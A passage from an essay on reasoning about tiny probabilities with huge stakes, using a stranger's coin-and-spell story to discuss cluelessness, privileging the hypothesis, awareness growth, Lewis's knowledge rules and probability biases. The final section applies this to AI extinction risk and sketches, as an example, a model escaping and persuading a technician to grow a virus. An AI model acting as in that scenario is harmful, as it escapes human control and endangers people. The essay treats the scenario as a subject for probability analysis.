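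Jeff Jordan, who defends Pascal's wager, suggests dismissing outlandish gods with no tradition behind them, which would remove Cargile's. William Lycan and George Schlesinger, who also defend the wager, argue that an absolutely perfect being is a simpler idea than its rivals because it leaves fewer questions open about what the being is like. But appealing to tradition does not remove the conflict between long-established religions. The simplicity argument does not help with spells, since neither version of the stranger's spell involves anything perfect. An old custom of leaving coins on walls to prevent disasters would favour the stranger's version only if the custom were less likely to arise in the mirror world, and people might leave offerings out of fear in either world.

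### Cluelessness

Moral philosophers face a similar problem with everyday acts. Lenman (2000), in *Consequentialism and cluelessness*, argued that we don't know most of the consequences of our actions. Even trivial acts can affect which people are later born, with enormous effects that we can't trace. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman* compare the foreseeable consequences to a drop in the ocean.

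Sixteen years later, Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, used the example of helping an old woman across the road. Helping makes both people get home slightly later and delay others on the way. A delay of a few seconds can change which child a couple conceives, so helping might lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century. But every such story has an exact and equally plausible counterpart in which *not* helping leads to the dictator. Greaves thinks it is clear that we should give the two stories equal credence, so their expected effects cancel.

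The actual effects usually don't cancel. Someone who starts at zero and takes 10,000 random steps, each up or down by 1, will end up about 80 away from zero on average, though beforehand they have no reason to expect a positive result rather than a negative one. Similarly, if either version of the spell is real, the coin will save a great many people or kill them. Mirror worlds only mean that the passer-by has no reason to expect one outcome rather than the other.

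Lenman objected that equal credences depend on a principle of indifference, which requires equal probabilities for possibilities that the evidence does not distinguish. This principle can give contradictory results. If you know only that a book's cover is a single colour, red has a probability of 1/2 when the options are "red" and "not red", but 1/10 when the options are red and nine other colours. The same problem arises with the coin. If the passer-by can think of two ways a coin might prevent the spell and three ways it might trigger it, counting them equally puts the odds at 3 to 2 against leaving it.

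Greaves replied that some restricted form of the principle must be right, because doctors and scientists rely on similar reasoning when they interpret trials, even though nobody knows exactly how to state the restriction. The principle applies most clearly to exact counterparts. In the dictator example, the two possibilities can also roughly cancel if their probabilities differ slightly. If the dictator would kill 10 million people, a difference of 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> is worth only 10 cents at $10 million per life. The same difference would be worth 10<sup>92</sup> dollars if the stranger threatened 10<sup>100</sup> people.

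Greaves calls the cases with exact counterparts simple cluelessness. In complex cluelessness, we have some reasons to think that the unforeseeable effects of one act will be better, others to think they will be worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. The main example is giving money for bed nets that protect children from malaria. Saving children also changes the size of the population, perhaps for generations, and there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. Those arguments aren't symmetrical, so being unable to decide between them is no reason to give each side a probability of one half.

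Before she met anyone, the passer-by was in the simple case, because she had no reason to connect coins with either saving people or killing them. The stranger's words, the years of bare walls and any local custom could put her in the complex case. Duncan's comparison of scripture with morality already has that structure. *Cluelessness* suggests that a person in this position might have a range of probabilities instead of a single one. If the passer-by thinks q could be anything from half of p to twice p, and there are 1 million victims, leaving the coin is worth between a gain of $4 and a loss of $11 after subtracting the dollar.

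A liberal rule allows any act unless some alternative is better on every probability in the range, so she may leave the coin or keep it. A restrictive rule forbids an act if some alternative is better on even one of them, so it forbids both, although she has to do one. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, so cluelessness is a more serious problem than *Cluelessness* allows. The coin example gives that view some support, since people who look for a reason to tell two supposed counterparts apart can often find one.

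### Sums with no answer

Perfect mirror worlds would still leave a problem if there were infinitely many of them and no limit to the stakes. Suppose the first spell has a weight of 1/4 and stakes of 4 units, the second has a weight of 1/16 and stakes of 16 units, and so on. Each spell adds 1 to the expected value of leaving the coin, and its mirror subtracts 1. If we add each spell together with its own mirror, we get

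(1 − 1) + (1 − 1) + (1 − 1) + … = 0.

If we count the first spell alone and then add each mirror together with the next spell, we get

1 + (−1 + 1) + (−1 + 1) + … = 1.

If we count two spells for every mirror, the total keeps growing, even though we eventually count every mirror. The worlds have no particular order, so nothing makes zero the correct total.

*Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) proves a general result of this kind for priors based on computer programs. If a program can calculate a person's utility function and that function is unbounded, at least some of her expected utilities are undefined. The proof constructs hypotheses whose stakes grow as fast as the largest output among the first n programs in a list, as n increases. That output grows faster than any function a single program can calculate, and the hypotheses' probabilities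 can't shrink fast enough to offset this.

de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, reached a similar conclusion about choosing between policies, for agents whose utility depends only on what they perceive. The passer-by cares about people she will never see, so this second theorem doesn't apply to her directly, although de Blanc thought that it might extend to other kinds of utility. He suggested considering fewer possible worlds or using a utility function that no program can calculate, but thought that a bounded one was probably the simplest solution. If the passer-by limits value to 8 billion lives, her sums have definite answers, but at a weight of 1 in a trillion the two worlds must still balance almost exactly.

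## What does it tell us that someone chose to raise this scenario?

If the passer-by can't count on mirror worlds to cancel the spell exactly, it matters whether the stranger's words are evidence. He chose this spell from a billion he could have described. According to steps 3 and 4 of the argument, his choice draws her attention to the spell without making it any more likely. Whether that is right depends on how he chose it.

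### One name in a town of a million

In *Privileging the Hypothesis* (2009), Yudkowsky imagines a murder with no witnesses or fingerprints in Largeville, a town of a million people. One detective admits that nothing points to anyone in particular, but proposes that the police consider Mortimer Q. Snodgrass because he could have done it. Yudkowsky thinks this violates Mortimer's rights even without an accusation, unless the detective has some reason for naming him, such as an informant's hearsay that a court wouldn't accept.

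Twenty bits of evidence multiply the odds on a hypothesis by about a million. The police therefore need about that much to get from "one of a million residents" to even odds that a particular person did it. If they start discussing Mortimer as a serious suspect because a detective said his name, they are acting as though they already had most of that evidence.

Yudkowsky makes the same point with a billion boxes, one of which contains a diamond. It takes 27 bits of evidence to narrow the boxes down to ten, and only 4 more to have a better than even chance of picking the right one. So nearly nine-tenths of the evidence is needed to decide which boxes are worth a closer look. Singling out the stranger's spell from a billion alternatives takes about 30 bits, in addition to the evidence needed to show that spells exist.

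When people are discussing only a few hypotheses, new evidence can look much stronger than it is. Suppose three detectives each name a personal enemy as the suspect. Mortimer has brown hair, Frederick has black hair, and Helen is blonde. A witness then says that the person leaving the scene had brown hair, and the police conclude that Mortimer did it. If 400,000 of the city's million residents have brown hair, the testimony only raises the probability that Mortimer did it from 1 in a million to 1 in 400,000. The police overlooked the other 399,999 brown-haired residents because nobody had mentioned them.

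It is easier to accuse someone of this mistake than to show that they have made it. Yudkowsky's examples in *Privileging the Hypothesis* include quantum theories on which only one outcome of a measurement really happens. He claims that there is no evidence at all for these theories and that people take them seriously because of a historical accident. A physicist who favours such a theory could answer that we only ever see one outcome, and that this is a good reason to propose it. To settle whether anyone has privileged the hypothesis, we would have to judge the evidence for it, which is what the two sides disagree about. Magic is an easier case, because few people claim to have good evidence for it.

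### Privileged questions

Qiaochu Yuan's *Privileging the Question* (2013) extends the idea from answers to questions. Yuan's examples are gay marriage, gun control and immigration, which the US media often discussed. Yuan doubted that these were the most important questions even within politics, and guessed that the media chose them to attract viewers. A person can reason flawlessly about such a question without asking where it came from, and doing so leaves her less time for better questions.

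Yuan suggests asking, "What do I plan on doing with an answer to this question?" For the worst privileged questions, the answer is often "nothing". Yuan makes an exception for intellectual curiosity, and one reader asked why that exception shouldn't cover political questions too. Another reader pointed out that a question can become important because everyone is discussing it, since a person who won't take a side may end up with enemies and no allies.

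The passer-by does plan to use the answer, to decide whether to leave the coin. But even a perfectly reliable answer would be worth only 10 cents to her on average, because it would change what she does only if the spell is real. If she values her time at $30 an hour, she should spend no more than 12 seconds on the question.

### When a mention is evidence

We can treat the stranger's telling of the story like any other observation:

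new odds = old odds × (chance he tells it if it is true ÷ chance he tells it if it is false).

The part in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If he would have told the story whether or not it was true, the ratio is 1 and her odds don't change. With the original figures, she would break even at a ratio of 10.

The ratio varies widely among the detectives in Largeville. One who draws names from a hat has a 1 in a million chance of naming Mortimer, guilty or not, so the ratio is 1. It is also 1 for a detective who names an enemy, if their quarrel has nothing to do with the murder. But suppose there is a 50% chance that a detective has found out who did it, and she otherwise draws a name from the hat. If Mortimer is guilty, she names him about half the time. If he is innocent, she names him only if she happens to draw his name, about 1 time in 2 million. The ratio is then about a million, which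 is worth all 20 bits. The police should think there is a 50% chance that Mortimer did it, even if she refuses to explain herself.

If she does explain, they should weigh what her informant said and stop treating her choice of name as separate evidence. Otherwise they would count the informant's story twice.

A swindler who tells everyone he meets that a spell will kill 10,000 people, because this gets him coins, would say so whether or not it was true, so the ratio is 1. It could be even lower, since someone who really controlled such a spell would probably have little reason to ask for $1. If people with real powers told this story half as often as swindlers do, then after you heard it, leaving the coin would be worth only 5 cents.

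The passer-by doesn't know what kind of speaker she has met. The table gives four possibilities, all with 10,000 victims and a starting weight of 1 in a trillion.

| How the stranger comes to tell the story | Chance he tells it if it is true | Chance he tells it if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Value of leaving the coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He picks one of a billion spells at random | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | 1 | 10 cents |
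| He always tells the story that earns him coins | 100% | 100% | 1 | 10 cents |
| He has a 1 in 1,000 chance of knowing the truth, and otherwise tells one of 100 stock stories | 1.1% | 1% | 1.1 | 11 cents |
| He has a 1 in 1,000 chance of knowing the truth, and otherwise picks one of a billion spells at random | 0.1% | 1 in a billion | 1 million | $100,000 |

In the last two rows, the stranger has the same chance of knowing something, but the values differ by a factor of almost a million. Someone who invents spells at random would almost never hit on the real one, just as a newspaper that misprints a lottery result would almost never print the winning number. The stranger could therefore agree that he might have named any of the billion rival spells, and argue that this counts in his favour because a liar would be very unlikely to name the right one.

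But if the stranger would have told some such story anyway, his words can only be evidence of which spell is in force, not of whether any spell is. Suppose the passer-by lowers the chance that any of the billion spells is in force from the implausible 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a billion. The stranger in the last row then raises the value of leaving the coin to only 10 cents.

She also has reason to doubt that he chose at random. A swindler could come back later for a $1 coin on a wall, but he would have no use for a button on a doorstep. The request therefore fits the second and third rows much better than the fourth. The chance that he would tell the story if it were true can't exceed 100%, so if a man like this would have more than a 10% chance of telling it when it was false, the ratio must be below 10.

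### Ideas with bad origins

A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves a hypothesis as probable as it was before, so a bad reason for raising a hypothesis doesn't refute it. Suppose a detective names Mortimer out of hatred, and the police later find the knife with a fingerprint that matches Mortimer and would match only 1 in 10 million innocent people. His odds of being guilty rise from 1 in a million to 10 to 1 in favour, whatever the detective's motives were. Likewise, the passer-by isn't justified in lowering the spell's weight to zero just because she learns that the stranger wants her money.

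Motives do affect how people search for evidence. If the police investigate only Mortimer, they will probably find evidence that fits him, because many facts about a murderer also fit thousands of innocent residents.

A harder objection is that someone had to be the first to suggest each true hypothesis. *Privileging the Hypothesis* requires a person to have evidence before she brings an idea to other people's attention. Taken strictly, this rule would stop anyone from suggesting an idea in order to test it. Whether an untested suggestion is worth following up depends on how many alternatives there are and how much work each test takes. If checking an alibi takes an hour, the police can check ten suspects in ten hours, even with no reason to start with any particular one. Finding the culprit by checking the residents of Largeville in random order would take 500,000 hours on average, or about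 240 years for one detective working 40 hours a week.

By that standard, the passer-by can reasonably ask the stranger to make the coin float, because the test takes only a few seconds and the question doesn't deserve much more time than that.

### Possibilities nobody had considered

A remark can also change a person's probabilities without carrying any evidence, if it introduces a possibility she had never thought of. The standard rule for learning, conditionalisation, doesn't cover this. Under that rule, when a person learns that A is true, her new probability for B is the one she previously gave B assuming A was true. The rule only redistributes probability among possibilities she already had in mind.

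In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson describe someone wondering which film her local cinema will show tonight. She expects it to be in French or German, and to be a thriller or a comedy. Realising that the language could be easy or difficult divides her old possibilities more finely, while realising that the film could be a drama adds a new one. If she had been certain that it would be a thriller or a comedy, conditionalisation could never give a drama any probability.

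The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for these cases, called Reverse Bayesianism. It requires the probabilities of the old possibilities to stay in the same ratio. Suppose the film-goer gave a thriller 60% and a comedy 40%, and now gives a drama 10%. Under the rule, the thriller falls to 54% and the comedy to 36%, so a thriller is still one and a half times as likely as a comedy.

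Steele and Stefánsson argue that a reasonable person may break this rule. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she had to work late, and you become convinced they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for your birthday. You now think an affair is less likely relative to their simply being close friends, so the ratio between two of your old possibilities has changed. The ratio can also change when a person only divides her existing possibilities more finely. If the film-goer thinks that the cinema's owner is simple-minded and that thrillers tend to use easy language, thinking about difficulty for the first time makes her more confident that the film is a thriller.

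A defender of the rule could split these cases into two steps. The new possibility would first be added with the old ratios intact, and the ratios would then change in response to evidence. Steele and Stefánsson reply that no new evidence arrives between the two steps, so the change in ratios would be hard to explain. In *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, Anna Mahtani raises a separate problem for the rule and argues that no plausible restriction of it gives the right results. Roussos (2024) draws a different lesson from Mahtani's cases in *Awareness revision and belief extension*. He thinks we first need an account of how a person's set of possibilities changes, and then a rule for extending that person's beliefs to the new ones.

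Some philosophers think people should reserve some probability for "something else" from the start. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that anyone can make much sense of a possibility made up of everything they cannot describe. The complexity prior avoids this difficulty by giving every program a weight in advance, but no person has thought of every program.

The surprise party is a problem for step 4. Your friend may have been guessing, so the suggestion was no evidence of a party. You were still right to change your mind, because a party would explain something you had already seen, your partner at the door. The stranger's spell doesn't explain anything the passer-by has seen. She has also known about magic since childhood, so his story only divides a familiar possibility into smaller ones, which gives her no reason to think magic more likely than before. Step 4 therefore holds for the spell but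 needs an exception for new ideas that explain existing evidence.

### David Lewis's rule of attention

Lewis (1996) argued in *Elusive knowledge* that mentioning a possibility can take away a person's knowledge even if it gives her no evidence. On his definition, she knows something if her evidence rules out every possibility in which it is false, except those that "we are properly ignoring". Here "we" means the people discussing what she knows. Nobody can rule out a demon who deceives all our senses, but in daily life we ignore demons, so we know a great deal. Under the Rule of Attention, we can't properly ignore a possibility while we are attending to it, however far-fetched it is.

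Before she met the stranger, the passer-by could truly say she knew that nobody's life depended on her coin. She had never ruled out the spell, but she was ignoring it. Now that he has brought it up, she can't truly say she knows this until she stops thinking about the spell.

It doesn't follow that she should leave the coin. Lewis describes a jury that hears a far-fetched possibility from the defence counsel. The jurors may wish he had never mentioned it, and there may be no definite answer to whether they still know that the accused is guilty. But Lewis says it matters more how strongly they should believe in the accused's guilt and whether they should convict. The passer-by's decision likewise depends on the weight she gives the spell, which was 1 in a trillion before the conversation and still is. Lewis thought that we talk about knowledge only because we aren't clever enough to keep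 track of every possibility and its probability.

Under another of Lewis's rules, a person may not ignore a possibility if she gives it, or ought to give it, a high enough degree of belief, and the threshold is lower when a mistake would be disastrous. Even so, Lewis lets jurors in a murder trial ignore the possibility that a marvellously well-trained dog fired the shot. They would have to consider it if the victim's mortal enemy were the world's greatest dog trainer. The passer-by has no comparable evidence about the stranger.

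Lewis expected some readers to reject the Rule of Attention. They could change his definition to exclude possibilities we *could* properly have ignored, and then talking about a demon would not change what anyone knows. He called this a standoff. He designed the rule to explain why sceptical arguments seem irresistible while we listen to them, and people who find them easy to resist don't need the explanation.

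Blome-Tillmann, in *Knowledge and Presuppositions*, develops Michael Williams's objection that the Rule of Attention makes knowledge too hard to keep. Suppose you see your teenage son sneaking out of his window at night. The next morning, he says that you might have dreamt it. Under the rule, you no longer know that he went out, which seems absurd. Blome-Tillmann answers that you can think about the dream without taking it seriously. Under his replacement rule, we can't ignore a possibility if it is compatible with what the speakers take for granted in their conversation. The passer-by could then listen to the stranger, refuse to take the spell seriously, and still know that her coin makes no difference.

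But the reviewer of his later book objects in *Knowledge and Presuppositions* (Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews) that people can decide for themselves what to take for granted. Someone could admit that the bank may well have changed its hours, and that finding it closed would be very bad for her, and still insist that she knows it will be open on Saturday. The reviewer suggests a rule against ignoring any possibility that is serious enough. If the seriousness of the stranger's spell depends on its weight and its stakes, thinking about it doesn't make it more serious.

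### From thought experiment to advice

Philosophers often discuss magic without any evidence for it. They aren't privileging a hypothesis, because the description of a thought experiment determines what is true in it. Suppose a spell will kill 10,000 people tonight unless you leave a $1 coin on a wall. If a philosopher asks what you should do, the answer is to leave the coin. Replying that spells don't exist would be a mistake, as it would be for a physics student to refuse to calculate the speed of a block on a frictionless slope because every slope has friction. The billion rival spells and the mirror world are also irrelevant, because they aren't part of the case.

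Answering a hypothetical scenario can help you learn about your values or test a principle. For example, someone who believes we should never give in to threats has to say whether she would let 10,000 people die to save a dollar. An actual threat is rarely as good a test of the principle, because she could always refuse for a different reason, that the person making it was probably lying.

A principle about all threats covers a magic spell, even though the spell breaks the laws of nature. Some people deny that such cases can teach us anything about ethics, because ethics is about what to do and nobody will ever have to deal with a spell. That is a good objection to stories that contradict themselves, since they don't describe any situation a principle could apply to, but the spell story doesn't contradict itself. A more practical worry is that people may not manage to assume that the spell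 is real. Someone who is reluctant to leave the coin may be thinking of how such strangers behave in ordinary life, and then her reluctance would reveal little about whether she accepts the principle.

Practical advice also depends on how likely the situation is to be real. Imagine a philosopher asks the passer-by over dinner whether she would leave a coin on a wall to stop a deadly spell, and she says yes. He then points out that there is a wall outside the restaurant. She can keep her coin without contradicting herself, because she only agreed to leave it if the spell were real. Leaving the coin would be worth $100 billion in that case, but if the probability of the spell being real is 1 in a trillion, the expected value is 10 cents.

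Her answer could have practical consequences if somebody else acted on it, as Omega does when he predicts who would pay him. But she would need evidence that someone like Omega was watching, and the philosopher's question doesn't provide any, because he would have asked it whether or not anyone was watching.

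## Does talking about a scenario make it seem likelier?

The philosopher's question over dinner gave the passer-by no evidence that a spell was in force. She could still go home thinking it slightly more likely, because people often judge an event's probability by how easily they can imagine or remember it. Psychologists call this shortcut the availability heuristic. It usually works, since common events are easier to remember than rare ones, but a vivid conversation also makes an improbable event easy to imagine.

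With the original figures, her estimate would have to rise tenfold before she left the coin, so the size of the effect matters as well as whether it exists.

### Imagining an outcome

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) tested the idea in two experiments. Before the US presidential election between Jimmy Carter and Gerald Ford, some of the 97 undergraduates in the first experiment imagined Carter winning and others imagined Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than the others did. In the second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined either a good or a bad season for a champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would play in a major bowl game, but the two groups predicted similar season records.

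Earlier researchers had found that people think an event more likely after explaining how it could happen, and thought this was because an explanation creates causal connections. Carroll asked some participants to explain the outcome as well as imagine it, and they gave the same predictions as those who only imagined it. Imagining the outcome was therefore enough to make it seem likelier, which supports the availability heuristic.

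Gregory and colleagues found in 1982 that people who imagined winning a contest or being arrested came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. Homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe to it. These were ordinary events, and people could easily change their minds about them. Someone who has never seen a spell work may have much firmer views about magic.

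### Adding detail to a story

Suppose the stranger adds that a baker cast the spell after a quarrel with the mayor. The story now has a motive and sounds more believable, but it must be less probable, because the spell could be real without the baker. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A | B).

The probability of A given B can't be more than 1, so A and B together can't be more probable than B alone. If the spell has a weight of 1 in a trillion, and a baker cast it in half of the worlds where it is real, the longer story has a weight of 1 in 2 trillion. If only the baker's spell counted, the value of leaving the coin would fall from 10 cents to 5.

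Adding an event to a scenario can't make it more probable, but people's estimates often rise. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, questioned 115 people at a 1982 forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and that suspension. The second group's average was more than three times as high. The forecasters also answered a question about oil, and 245 students answered one about a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people. The averages below are geometric means, which are less affected by a few very high answers than ordinary averages are.

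| Event | Event alone | Added cause | Event with the cause | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension of US–Soviet relations | 0.14% | Russian invasion of Poland | 0.47% | 3.4 |
| 30% fall in US oil consumption | 0.22% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.36% | 1.6 |
| Flood in North America | 2.2% | Earthquake in California | 3.1% | 1.4 |

Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people find it easier to judge how likely a break in relations would be if Russia invaded Poland than how likely both are to happen together. The first probability is higher, and they suggested that it raises people's estimate of the second.

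If the passer-by's estimate rose by the largest of these ratios, leaving the coin would be worth about 34 cents, so she would still keep it. With a million victims, leaving the coin was already worthwhile before her estimate rose. But nobody knows whether the ratios would be similar for probabilities near 1 in a trillion, since the forecasters were estimating probabilities of tenths of a percent.

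No forecaster contradicted himself, because each saw only one version of the question. Mentioning Poland may also have reminded one group of a real danger that the other had overlooked, just as the friend's remark about a surprise party introduced a new explanation. If 0.47% was a reasonable estimate for both events happening together, the other group's 0.14% was too low, because a suspension for any reason must be at least as probable as one that accompanies an invasion.

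Forgetting a possible cause can't explain what happens when people see both statements together. In the best-known example, Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Participants compared "Linda is a bank teller" with "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement". The second statement can't be more probable, but most participants thought it was.

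| Task | Participants | Chose or rated the longer statement higher |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable statement | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
| Rate each statement's probability | 119 undergraduates | 82% |
| The same, with "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" added to the shorter statement | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on for $10 | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
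| Rate each statement's probability | 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses | 36% |

Tversky and Kahneman explained these answers by representativeness, which means judging probability by how well something fits a model or stereotype. When they described Linda only as a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone ranked the statements correctly. A causal link can have a similar effect. They told 171 students about a secretive businessman under police investigation and asked them to judge several possibilities. When one possibility was that he had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police", half of the students thought it more likely than his being a drug addict. When it was just that he had killed an employee, only 23% did. The baker's quarrel could make the stranger's story more convincing in the same way.

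Asking for numbers of people instead of percentages reduces the error. In a question about heart attacks, 65% of 147 students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 *and* had had a heart attack than for men of any age who had had one. When the researchers asked a different group how many of 100 men fitted each description, the error rate was 25%. It fell to 11% when they first asked how many of the men were over 55.

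The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that many supposed biases, including this one, disappear when people think about frequencies. In *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, Collins sympathises with Gigerenzer's wider programme more than with his attempt to overturn the original findings. The fall from 65% to 25% supports a weaker claim than Gigerenzer's, since a quarter of the students still made the mistake. But Tversky and Kahneman designed their questions to produce errors, so the 85% error rate on the Linda question doesn't measure how often people make such errors in everyday life.

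People who know the conjunction rule, that each added detail lowers the probability of a particular story, can also misuse it. If a critic divides one route to a diplomatic crisis into 20 steps and gives each a 90% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole route has a probability of only about 12%. The crisis may still be likely, because it could also happen by other routes.

### What a list leaves out

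A fault tree is a diagram that lists the ways a system could fail. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein studied one for a car that fails to start. The full version had six named categories, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged in each category. Other groups saw versions with three of the named categories missing, and should have counted the failures from those categories under "all other problems".

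Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, reported that people made little of this adjustment. The 93 students who saw the full tree attributed 7.8% of failures to "other" on average. With the starting system, the ignition and mischief removed, that share should have risen to 46.8%, but the 29 students who saw the shortened tree put it at only 14% on average. They assigned most of the missing failures to the categories they could still see. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26.4% to 43.2%.

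Professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience did only slightly better. They gave "other" problems 21.5%, but would have needed to give 44.1% to match the answers of mechanics who saw the full tree. Another study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased, although they also adjusted too little.

The fault tree also shows what can happen when someone divides one possibility into several. Participants attributed about 30% more failures to the same set of problems when it had two branches instead of one. Tversky and Koehler explained effects of this kind in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can have different probabilities. If s stands for the support that a description has in someone's mind, the judged probability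 of A rather than B is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Suppose "death from an accident" has a support of 2 and "death from another cause" has a support of 8, so the judged probability of an accident is 20%. "Death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" describes the same event as "death from an accident", but this wording might raise the support to 3 and the probability to about 27%. Listing the other causes instead might raise their support to 12, and the probability of an accident would fall to about 14%. Psychologists call this kind of listing "unpacking".

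Participants might take a list as a hint that the researchers consider its contents likely. To rule this out, Tversky and Koehler asked people to take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate what percentage of couples have that many children. The digit contained no hint, but the average estimates for all the digits still added up to more than 100%. Tversky and Koehler also found unpacking effects among Stanford physicians judging a hypothetical emergency patient.

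Not every result fits the theory. According to *Support Theory*, the judged probabilities of two alternatives should add up to 100%. In 1999, Macchi and colleagues asked some people how probable it was that alcohol freezes at a lower temperature than gasoline, and asked others how probable the reverse was. The average answers added up to less than 100%.

Unpacking can make an estimate more accurate by reminding people of causes they had forgotten, or less accurate by leading them to exaggerate causes they already knew about. The stranger has described his spell to the passer-by in detail and said nothing about the alternatives. She can balance this by listing reasons why someone would tell this story when no spell is in force. He might be a swindler, a prankster, an actor preparing for a part, or a sincere man with a delusion. She could also describe a few of the billion rival spells in as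 much detail as he described his.

### Can people use a probability of 1 in a trillion?

Several experiments suggest that people have trouble judging very small probabilities even when nobody is trying to persuade them. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, found that people overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones. In *Facts vs. Fears*, participants estimated that botulism killed 183 Americans a year, when it killed about two, and that strokes killed 7,109, when they killed about 209,000.

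They even estimated that smallpox killed 57 people a year, when it killed nobody. In a population of 205 million, 57 deaths a year is a risk of about 1 in 3.6 million per person. Someone who gave a spell the same probability would consider it about 280,000 times as likely as the passer-by does, and would value leaving the coin at nearly $28,000.

People also overestimate how likely they are to be right. In another experiment by the same researchers, participants chose which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that their choice was correct. When they gave odds of 1,000 to 1, they were right 81% of the time. When they gave odds of a million to one or higher, they were right 90% of the time, so odds of 9 to 1 would have been appropriate. The evidence against magic is much better than most people's memory of mortality statistics, so these results don't imply a 10% chance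 that spells work. They do suggest that people can't tell 1 in a million from 1 in a trillion by how certain they feel, and that difference would determine what the passer-by should do. She has to rely on an argument such as the count of rival spells to find the figure, and she would do well to write the figure down before the stranger starts talking.

People may ignore accurate figures even when they have them. Slovic and colleagues reported that a car journey had a 1 in 3.5 million chance of ending in a fatal accident and a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disabling injury. Leaving off a seat belt for one trip seems reasonable at those odds, but over 40,000 trips the chance of death is about 1% and the chance of at least one disabling injury is about 33%. In a pilot study, people who considered the lifetime risks viewed seat belts more favourably than people who considered one trip at a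 time. Repetition makes much less difference to the spell, because even 40,000 independent chances of 1 in a trillion add up to only about 1 in 25 million.

People can also react too strongly. Rottenstreich and Hsee argued in 2001 that strong feelings about an outcome make people less sensitive to its probability. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls it probability neglect when people focus on how bad an outcome would be and pay little attention to how likely it is. Someone who thinks only about the 10,000 deaths would leave the coin whether the chance was 1 in a thousand or 1 in a trillion. A driver who treats every small risk as zero makes the opposite choice but also ignores the probability.

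### Dangers that nobody mentions

A person who never hears about a rare danger can easily give it too little weight. Slovic and colleagues reported in 1980 that roughly 1 in 300 dams failed when the reservoir was first filled. At that rate, an engineer who has watched 50 dams fill has about an 85% chance of never having seen one fail. Engineers at the time typically did not calculate a probability of failure for new dams. A congressional committee blamed the 1976 collapse of the Teton Dam on engineers who were certain they had solved the serious problems that arose during construction.

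In 2004, Hertwig and colleagues studied what psychologists call decisions from experience, in which people learn about a gamble by sampling its results instead of reading a description of the odds. They found that people making these decisions tend to choose as if rare outcomes were less likely than they are, partly because a small sample often contains no rare outcomes.

Natural disasters have a similar effect on what people expect. The geographer Robert Kates, whom Slovic and colleagues quote, found in 1962 that people living on flood plains were "very much prisoners of their experience". They seldom worried about floods larger than those they had recently seen. Sales of earthquake insurance rise sharply after an earthquake and then fall as people forget it.

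Talking about a danger can correct this neglect, but it can also make people exaggerate the danger. Scientists who worked on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, warned the public about a remote risk of contamination. According to an account that Slovic and colleagues cite, people at first praised them for their sense of responsibility. The discussion then moved to more and more frightening scenarios, and many people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical. Similarly, an engineer who lists the unlikely ways nuclear waste could escape from a salt bed may alarm an audience he meant to reassure.

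News coverage may have a similar effect. Diseases killed about 16 times as many Americans as accidents did, but two newspapers in a study by Combs and Slovic printed more than three times as many articles about accidents as about diseases. People's estimates of the deaths from each cause closely followed the number of deaths the papers had reported, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.85 after the researchers controlled for the true death rates. Slovic and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove the coverage misled readers, because newspapers also write about what readers already consider important.

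We can use the record of dam failures to check whether a conversation has made someone's estimate of the danger more or less accurate. If an engineer who had been ignoring the danger learns that 1 in 300 dams fails, he should raise his estimate to about that figure, but a vivid description of a collapse gives him no reason to raise it to 1 in 3. The stranger can offer no such record for his spell, so we can't check estimates of it this way.

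## Which extreme AI scenarios are like worlds with magic?

Engineers can check their estimate of a dam's chance of failing against the record of past dam failures, but there is no such record for human extinction caused by artificial intelligence. People who want to dismiss the danger sometimes compare it to the stranger's spell, because both seem to combine a tiny probability with an enormous stake. Whether the comparison is fair depends on which probability they mean.

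### The catastrophe, the story and the person

Someone who says "the chance is tiny" may mean the chance that AI causes a catastrophe by any route, the chance that one detailed story about it comes true, or the chance that something she does will change the outcome. The last two are nearly always tiny, even if a catastrophe is quite likely.

Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is 10%. A novelist describes one in which a certain company's model escapes in a certain year, persuades a technician to grow a virus, and so on for nine details. If each detail has a 1 in 10 chance given the catastrophe and the earlier details, the novel has a 1 in 10 billion chance of coming true. A reader could be almost certain that it won't and still accept the 10% estimate, because nearly all of that 10% comes from catastrophes that would happen in other ways. The same reasoning applies to detailed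 forecasts such as *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025.

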